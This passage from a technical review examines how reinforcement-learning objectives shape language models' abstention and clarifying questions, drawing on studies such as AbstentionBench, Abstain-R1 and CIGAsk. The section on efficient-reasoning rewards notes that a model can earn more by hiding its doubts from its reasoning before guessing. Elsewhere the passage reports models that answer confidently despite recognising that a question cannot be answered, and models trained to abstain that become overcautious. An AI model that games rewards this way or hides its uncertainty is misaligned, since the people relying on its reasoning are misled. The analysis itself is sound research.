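Under expected reward, most of the pressure to stop abstaining comes from problems that the model usually solves, where "I don't know" is a mistake. On a problem that it solves 1% of the time (t = 0.01), admitting ignorance would often be the better response, and the pressure is only 2% as strong as at t = 0.5. Log-success training applies the same pressure to both. MaxRL with 16 rollouts would apply about 0.14 at t = 0.01, because its weights are limited. So when a grader gives no credit for abstaining, putting more weight on hard prompts makes the model lose abstention faster.

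Ordinary training contains no unanswerable problems, so the fall in refusals on the test sets must come from updates on answerable ones. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so when it learns never to say "I don't know" about solvable competition problems, it also stops saying it about unanswerable questions, such as those about aliens.

### The small model that barely changed

With 10% altered problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still refused almost none of the mathematical test questions. With 30%, its average refusal rate on the unanswerable test sets jumped to about 0.9, while its accuracy on answerable problems stayed near 0.49.

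One possible explanation is that the small model could not tell altered problems from intact ones early in training. If a share f of the problems is altered and the model treats all problems alike, the average reward is f for "I don't know" and (1−f)t for an answer. Training on expected reward then teaches the model to stop saying "I don't know" unless f is greater than t/(1+t), which is one third when t = 0.5. With only 10% of problems altered, the model could stop saying it before learning when to say it. The three larger models did learn at 10%, so on this account they must have started to tell the problems apart sooner.

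The log-success objective would treat the same model differently. It would maximise

f × log r + (1−f) × log(1−r),

plus a term that doesn't depend on r. This is highest at r = f, so the model would keep saying "I don't know" in 10% of its responses even before it could recognise an altered problem. Idealised GRPO would keep the phrase in only about 1% of responses at t = 0.5, and with groups of 8 it would lose it altogether. These are predictions from a one-number model, and the experiment didn't test them.

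### What the comparison isolates

Leaving unanswerable prompts out of training is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can lose "I don't know" when no training prompt rewards it. It doesn't show what happens when unanswerable prompts are kept at a reduced weight. Shi and colleagues varied the number of altered problems but did not vary the weight as a function of p. They used one rollout per prompt, so they couldn't measure each prompt's pass rate at each step.

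The distinction matters when a developer adds unanswerable prompts to a pipeline that also filters by pass rate. The success probability on an altered problem is the refusal rate, so if the model rarely refuses, a filter that keeps only prompts with pass rates of 20–80% will remove most of the added examples.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, found a similar loss with GRPO, which does weight prompts by pass rate. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a round of supervised training on abstention, then trained it on the altered problems from Shi and colleagues, mixed with answerable ones in a ratio of about 30 to 70. Answering "I don't know" to a solvable problem cost the model 1 point. They also trained versions without unanswerable data and without the penalty:

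| Model | Refuses unanswerable questions | Wrongly refuses answerable ones | Accuracy on answerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable data | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Full method, no penalty for wrong refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

Abstention reduced accuracy by about ten points here, much more than in the earlier experiment. When the full model answered, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the model without unanswerable data, so most of the lost accuracy came from questions the full model declined. Liang and colleagues also deliberately left out requests with unclear meaning. Their questions are clear but lack information, so the results don't show whether the model would detect two readings of the film request.

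### When a model never says it

A reward for abstaining can work only if the model sometimes abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and a value in between for "I don't know". If that value is −0.25, abstaining is the better choice whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 37.5%.

On open-ended mathematics, the small model Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct initially output "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. At that rate, the phrase would appear in only about one of every 400 groups of 8 rollouts. After GRPO training the rate was 0%, although the model still got 34% of the problems wrong.

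Jha and colleagues then added a supervised phase before reinforcement learning, in which they replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". The final model answered 35% of problems correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%, while a model trained without the supervised phase answered 66% correctly. The average score was also worse, at −0.11 compared with 0.32, under the experiment's own scoring rule, which gave "I don't know" −0.5 in that run. Random replacement teaches a model to abstain, but not when to do so. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had about 100 questions.

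### Abstention across stages of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, outdated facts or missing context. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A response counts as an abstention if it declines to give a definite answer, points out the problem or asks for clarification.

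Reasoning versions of two models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from. Both reasoning versions had learned to reason by imitating written-out solutions, so this figure doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

Tülu 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most types of question during supervised and preference training, although the supervised stage sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. Abstention then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers also makes the model less likely to abstain on questions without such answers, which fits the mechanism above.

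The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Training may therefore mostly remove the habit of saying "I don't know" and leave the ability to recognize unanswerable questions partly intact. That would help explain why a prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in AbstentionBench, and why the instruction-tuned models in Shi and colleagues' experiment often learned to refuse in fewer than 50 steps.

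### Reasoning models compared with people

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions and with people. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing. Even so, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned versions as a group did better at abstaining. The paired models may differ in training data as well as method, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

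People also recognised answerable questions more reliably than unanswerable ones, but they were better at abstaining than any of the reasoning models. They had some help, since they saw worked examples and chose between two buttons, one labelled "Not definitively answerable". People spent about the same time on both kinds of question. The models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though they typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

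Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward to make models stop at that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. On an unanswerable question, abstaining counts as correct. A model that spots the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns 0.92.

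Under this formula, a model that is going to guess earns more if it keeps its doubts out of its reasoning. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and guesses anyway earns 0.125, while one that guesses without mentioning it earns 0.5, because the last term is zero when the grader finds no sentence that mentions the gap. Abstaining still earns more than either.

They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on a mix of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable. The abstract reports an average improvement in abstention of 14.7%, and the results section reports a rise of 0.175 in the abstention rate. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

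The efficiency term probably didn't cause the improvement in abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained models with a plain correctness reward, which credited abstention on unanswerable questions but ignored length. On AbstentionBench questions with missing information or similar problems, three of the models abstained 69% of the time before training, 77% with the new reward and 85% with the plain one. The new reward preserved accuracy slightly better, at 72% against 69%. Including unanswerable questions in training and having the grader credit the right response to them seem to matter most for restoring abstention.

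### Newer models

Newer and larger models are not necessarily better at declining questions they can't answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 mostly open-weight models on 300 questions about features added to the game Minecraft after a cut-off date. When the models had five relevant passages from older documentation to consult, neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model replied that it lacked the answer.

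They also switched reasoning on and off in 13 models. When the models had no documentation, reasoning significantly reduced admissions of ignorance in eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and increased them in none. Most of the lost admissions became denials. For example, when asked how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides, one model replied that the game has no such item, but the developers had added it later. Since the parameters stayed the same, this is an effect of reasoning at the time of answering, separate from any effect of training. The result changes if denials count as abstentions.

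Thakur and colleagues tested the model from Liang and colleagues and two others trained to abstain. All three abstained more often than the models they were trained from, but attempted fewer answerable questions. The most cautious one abstained on 89% of the unanswerable questions and attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Other models in the comparison already had similar trade-offs, so the training made these three more cautious but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

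The leading models of late 2026 show progress on a related problem. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Google's model first on AA-Omniscience, the benchmarking firm's test of factual knowledge and hallucination. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Confident errors can evidently become rare in a very capable model, though we can't tell from the score which part of its training was responsible. The test also uses factual questions, so a model could be careful about obscure facts and still guess, without saying so, which films a 20M budget applies to.

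## Rewarding models for handling ambiguity

Rewarding "I don't know" helps little with the film request, which has two good answers. A useful response gives both or asks which one the user wants, and researchers have trained models to do each. Saparina and Lapata, who train models to list the readings, also connect the task to prompt weights. They make three quarters of their training examples ambiguous, partly because they think GRPO-type methods learn too little from hard examples.

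### Listing the readings

Their model first reasons about how someone might understand the question, then lists up to five readings, each with its own answer. The training data only needs to contain the valid answers, which can come from annotators who disagreed, so nobody has to write out the readings.

The grader pairs each listed answer with at most one stored answer, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, S. Two queries have a similarity of 1 if they return the same results and 0 otherwise. For conversational answers, similarity is the overlap in words. The reward is

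- S / (number of stored answers) if the question is ambiguous (recall),
- S / (number of listed answers) if the question is clear (precision).

On a clear request, a single correct query earns a reward of 1, and adding a wrong query lowers the reward to 0.5. Recall does not penalize extra queries, so on the film request, a list of five queries that includes both valid ones earns the same reward as a list of only those two.

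Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the DAPO recipe and 16 rollouts per prompt. They trained one model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and another on Ambrosia, a set of database requests. They also tested the second model on AmbiQT, a different set of database requests. The table shows how often each approach found every valid answer to an ambiguous question.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
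|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to list readings | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Supervised training | 20.3% | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

The first two test sets have only 123 and 131 ambiguous questions, but most of the gaps are large. GPT-5.4, a far larger model from March 2026, found every valid query for 16.0% of the Ambrosia questions when prompted to list readings. When the prompt asked the small model for a single query, ten samples together never covered all the readings of any ambiguous Ambrosia question, and the model never asked for clarification.

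### Whether oversampling corrects GRPO's weights

Abg-CoQA has 5,727 clear examples and 741 ambiguous ones, and Ambrosia has 2,380 clear and 1,026 ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeat the ambiguous examples until they outnumber the clear ones by three to one. If all the clear examples are kept, each ambiguous one from Abg-CoQA has to appear about 23 times.

Without this rebalancing, the share of ambiguous questions for which the model finds every answer drops to 15.5% on Abg-CoQA and 9.2% on Ambrosia. The mix of examples therefore matters a great deal, but the comparison does not isolate GRPO's difficulty bias, because both runs use the same objective. The paper they cite for that bias, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, actually argues that GRPO overweights very hard questions. That is true of GRPO's objective weight but not of its effective weight.

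The mix could also matter for a simpler reason. Suppose that the model cannot yet tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, and that it gives either one correct answer or two answers. On an ambiguous question both of the two are valid, and on a clear one only one is. If a share f of the examples is ambiguous, the average rewards are

- two answers: f + 0.5 × (1−f),
- one answer: 0.5 × f + (1−f).

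Giving two answers earns more reward than giving one only if f, the share of ambiguous examples, is above one half. Ambiguous examples make up 11% of Abg-CoQA and 30% of Ambrosia, so a single answer earns more with the original mix, while two answers earn more when the share is 75%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because rewards vary equally on ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

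A second ablation fits this explanation. On Abg-CoQA, Saparina and Lapata also reached the three-to-one ratio by discarding clear examples. The model then found every answer for 59.4% of ambiguous questions, nearly as many as with oversampling, but its word-overlap score fell from 72.9 to 62.3. So the ratio seems to matter more than repeating the ambiguous examples. To test the effect of GRPO's weights, one would keep the original mix of examples and change the objective, for example to MaxRL. Saparina and Lapata mention such changes as an alternative but leave them to future work.

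### Asking in a shopping dialogue

When a request has dozens of possible meanings, a list becomes unwieldy and asking a question may be more practical. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, published in November 2026, a scripted customer in a simulated shop refers to an item, and the assistant sees the items the customer might mean. At each turn, the assistant either names an item, which ends the episode, or asks about a feature such as brand or price, which the customer answers truthfully. The reward is 1 for naming the right item and −1 for a wrong one. Each question subtracts 0.1, and the assistant can ask at most three.

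Without training or instructions to identify the item, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked no question in 73.9% of the ambiguous episodes and asked at least one in 51.9% of the clear ones. Few of its questions concerned ambiguity. Of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions on a second test set, 234 were offers or follow-ups, such as proposing to add an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant.

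The researchers then trained the model to imitate an oracle that always asks about the feature that best narrows the list. After this training, the model asked questions in every ambiguous episode and in no clear one. Telling the two apart was easy because a clear episode lists only one item. Deciding when to stop asking was harder, but the model asked the same number of questions as the oracle in 98% of episodes.

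GRPO, starting from this model with 4 rollouts per episode, made it worse on average. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking needed second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of training, it asked only one question before answering in 84% of the episodes that needed at least two. On the second test set, the reported averages imply that one of the five models never asked a question. The paper does not explain why the two sets differ.

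GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have contributed to the collapse. Suppose one question has narrowed the list to two items. Three of the four rollouts ask again and then answer correctly, earning 0.8 each, while the fourth guesses. A lucky guess earns 0.9 and an unlucky one −1.1, so guessing earns more than asking on average only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. But when one reward in a group of four differs from three equal ones, GRPO assigns that rollout an advantage of +1.73 or −1.73, however large the difference is. A lucky gain of 0.1 counts as much as an unlucky loss of 1.9, whereas without the division the two advantages would be +0.075 and −1.425. As a result, when guesses are rare, GRPO does not discourage guessing on average if it succeeds half the time, and makes it more common if it succeeds 60% of the time. The division cannot fully explain the collapse,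 because GRPO does discourage guessing once several rollouts in a group are guessing.

The paper's alternative, BACE, keeps the imitation-trained model fixed and trains only a small chooser:

1. The fixed model writes a possible question and a possible answer.
2. A tracker works out which items the customer's replies have ruled out.
3. The chooser estimates the reward that each option would lead to, and picks the better one.

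Before reinforcement learning, the researchers play out both options at every turn of 150 episodes, so the chooser can learn the value of asking a question even where the model would rarely have asked one.

| Method | Average reward | Right number of questions, when two are needed | Right number, when three or more are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the oracle | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
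| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

The last column covers only 48 episodes, including some that no three questions could settle. BACE clearly beats GRPO but barely improves on imitation. All five BACE runs learned essentially the same rule, to ask while more than one item remains. The chooser receives the number of remaining items from the tracker, whereas GRPO's model had to infer it from the conversation. So the comparison does not show how much of BACE's advantage over GRPO comes from separating the decision from the writing. BACE also used more than five times as much computing time as GRPO.

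Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, split the task similarly for questions about images. They train one part on labelled examples to decide whether to ask a clarifying question, and use GRPO only to improve the clarifying questions.

### Paying for questions or charging for them

In the shopping task, a question always costs something and gains credit only through the final answer. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026), pays for questions directly. It adds two rewards to the score of the final answer, which runs from 0 to 1:

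- If the dataset labels a request as ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear request, asking costs 0.3 and not asking earns nothing extra.
- Each clarifying question earns 0.3 × log(P₁/P₀). Here P₁ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the correct answer when it sees the user's reply, and P₀ is the probability without the reply.

A question whose reply raises that probability from 10% to 40% earns a reward of about 0.42. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model behaved on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, after training with different combinations of these rewards.

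| Rewards used | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| With the information reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| With the ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked clarifying questions in tests. Rewarding the final answer gives some credit to a useful question, but the model trained this way still asked only occasionally. The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the increase. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

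Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on asking and do not use ambiguity labels in the reward:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer).

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The assistant reads the two penalties, α and β, in its prompt. It can give one answer or several, and it can ask one question first. A developer could set a high β and a low α for a driver, who cannot read a long list.

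Berant and colleagues train the assistant on selected conversations instead of with GRPO. For each request and pair of costs, they sample conversations with a simulated user and find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings of the request. They then fine-tune the assistant on the best conversations that follow it. Averaging over the readings makes it less likely that a lucky guess is mistaken for a good policy. A useful action can also become the training target even if it appeared in few conversations, much as log-success training gives full weight to a rare success.

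The resulting 9-billion-parameter model asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose. On AmbigQA, it asked in 55% of conversations when α was 0, 43% when α was 2, and 18% when α was 20. Prompting alone worked less well. As α rose from 0 to 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, from 24% to 50%, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, from 34% to 22%.

These rewards differ widely in how useful a question must be to be worth asking. The next table shows these thresholds in percentage points of answer accuracy, leaving out CIGAsk's information reward.

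| Reward | Asking pays on an ambiguous request if accuracy | Asking pays on a clear request if accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *When to Ask, When to Answer* | rises by more than 5 points | rises by more than 5 points |
| Berant and colleagues, α = 2 | rises by more than 2 points | rises by more than 2 points |
| Berant and colleagues, α = 20 | rises by more than 20 points | rises by more than 20 points |
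| CIGAsk | falls by less than 60 points | rises by more than 30 points |

CIGAsk therefore rewards the model for asking about requests labelled ambiguous, even when the reply makes the answer worse. This gives a clear signal early in training, when the model doesn't yet know how to use a reply, but it makes the result depend heavily on the labels.

### A model that asks one time in a hundred

Suppose a model asks about the budget in 1% of its rollouts on the film request. In the other 99%, it applies the budget limit to both genres, but the user wants it only on thrillers. If the grader accepts only a query, not a clarifying question, the model cannot learn to ask, whatever weight the prompt gets.

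If the grader credits the question, the success probability p is 0.01. At least one question then appears in 15% of groups of 16 rollouts and 47% of groups of 64. The table gives the effective weight at p = 0.01 and the time until the model asks in half its rollouts. The table's values hold if a single number controls how often the model asks and all the methods learn equally fast at p = 0.5.

| Method | Effective weight, 16 rollouts | Effective weight, 64 rollouts | Time to 50%, 16 rollouts | Time to 50%, 64 rollouts |
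|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 54 | 54 |
| GRPO | 0.037 | 0.067 | 32 | 23 |
| MaxRL | 0.14 | 0.46 | 11 | 6 |

With 16 rollouts per visit to a prompt, the model learns to ask in about a third as many visits under MaxRL as under GRPO, and a fifth as many as under RLOO. Larger groups also reduce the number of visits for GRPO and MaxRL, but a visit with 64 rollouts uses four times as many rollouts as a visit with 16. Since the number of visits falls by less than half, the same 64 rollouts would teach the model more if they were split over four visits. This ignores noise, which larger groups reduce.

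How often a model asks clarifying questions at the start of training can matter as much as the prompt weight. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses up to 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 5 rollouts per prompt, and about 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If a model asked a question in 1% of rollouts throughout a 300-step run, only about 75 of the rollout groups for ambiguous requests would contain one.

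None of these studies varied the prompt weights while keeping the reward fixed, so the weights' effect on learning to ask has been calculated but not tested. The CIGAsk ablation does directly show the effect of changing the reward.

### Asking too often

A model can also learn to treat clear questions as ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata measure this by precision on clear questions, the share of listed answers that are correct. On Abg-CoQA, precision was 82.1% without rebalancing and 40.7% with it, though the rebalanced model found the right answer more often. These figures imply that the rebalanced model listed roughly two answers per clear question, when only one was correct. Precision fell less on Ambrosia, from 81.7% to 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata consider extra readings preferable to a silent wrong guess where safety matters.

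Some of the extra entries are repetitions. In a published example based on the film request, the trained model listed five interpretations, four of which expressed the same reading in slightly different code. Software can remove such duplicates by running the queries and comparing the results. This is harder for conversational answers, where differently worded entries may mean the same thing.

The simplest way to evaluate clarifying questions is to measure how often a model asks one about a clear request, but the result depends on how easy clear requests are to recognise. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, all the trained methods scored essentially zero, but clear requests were easy to recognise because their lists had only one item. Comparing the number of questions with the oracle's is more informative there. Cao and colleagues make clear requests harder to recognise. They create clear examples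 by adding the missing fact to an ambiguous question, and they add irrelevant facts to other copies that still need clarification, so a model cannot use extra detail as a sign that a question is clear.

Another approach is to count turns. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests programming agents on tasks with missing or vague information and records the turn in which an agent obtains each missing fact. The average turn number leaves out facts the agent never obtains, so an agent that finds one fact in the first turn and then stops scores 1, while an agent that finds one fact in each of the first three turns gets a worse score of 2. The paper therefore also reports the share of missing facts recovered and a measure that combines the two. Every task in the benchmark needs clarification, so it does not test whether an agent also asks when it has no reason to.

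Berant and colleagues compare their model with a hindsight policy that picks the best sequence of actions for each request. On PACIFIC, their model asked about 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones, while the hindsight policy asked about 43.5% and 15.6%. The model therefore asked about clear requests only about 5 percentage points more often than the hindsight policy did. The hindsight policy probably asks about clear requests partly because a third of the conversations have no penalty for asking.

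CIGAsk's bonus encourages some unnecessary clarifying questions. Suppose the model estimates that a request is ambiguous with probability b and expects the user's reply to make no difference to its answer. Asking changes its expected reward by 0.6b − 0.3(1−b), which is positive when b is above one third. A model that follows this reward will therefore ask about many requests that it considers probably clear.

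Because most requests in PACIFIC are clear, the 26.0% asking rate on clear requests also means that users get many unnecessary questions. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, about 61% of the conversations in which the model asks a question involve a clear request. The same training on Gemma-2-9B produced a model that asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would reduce that share to about 17%.
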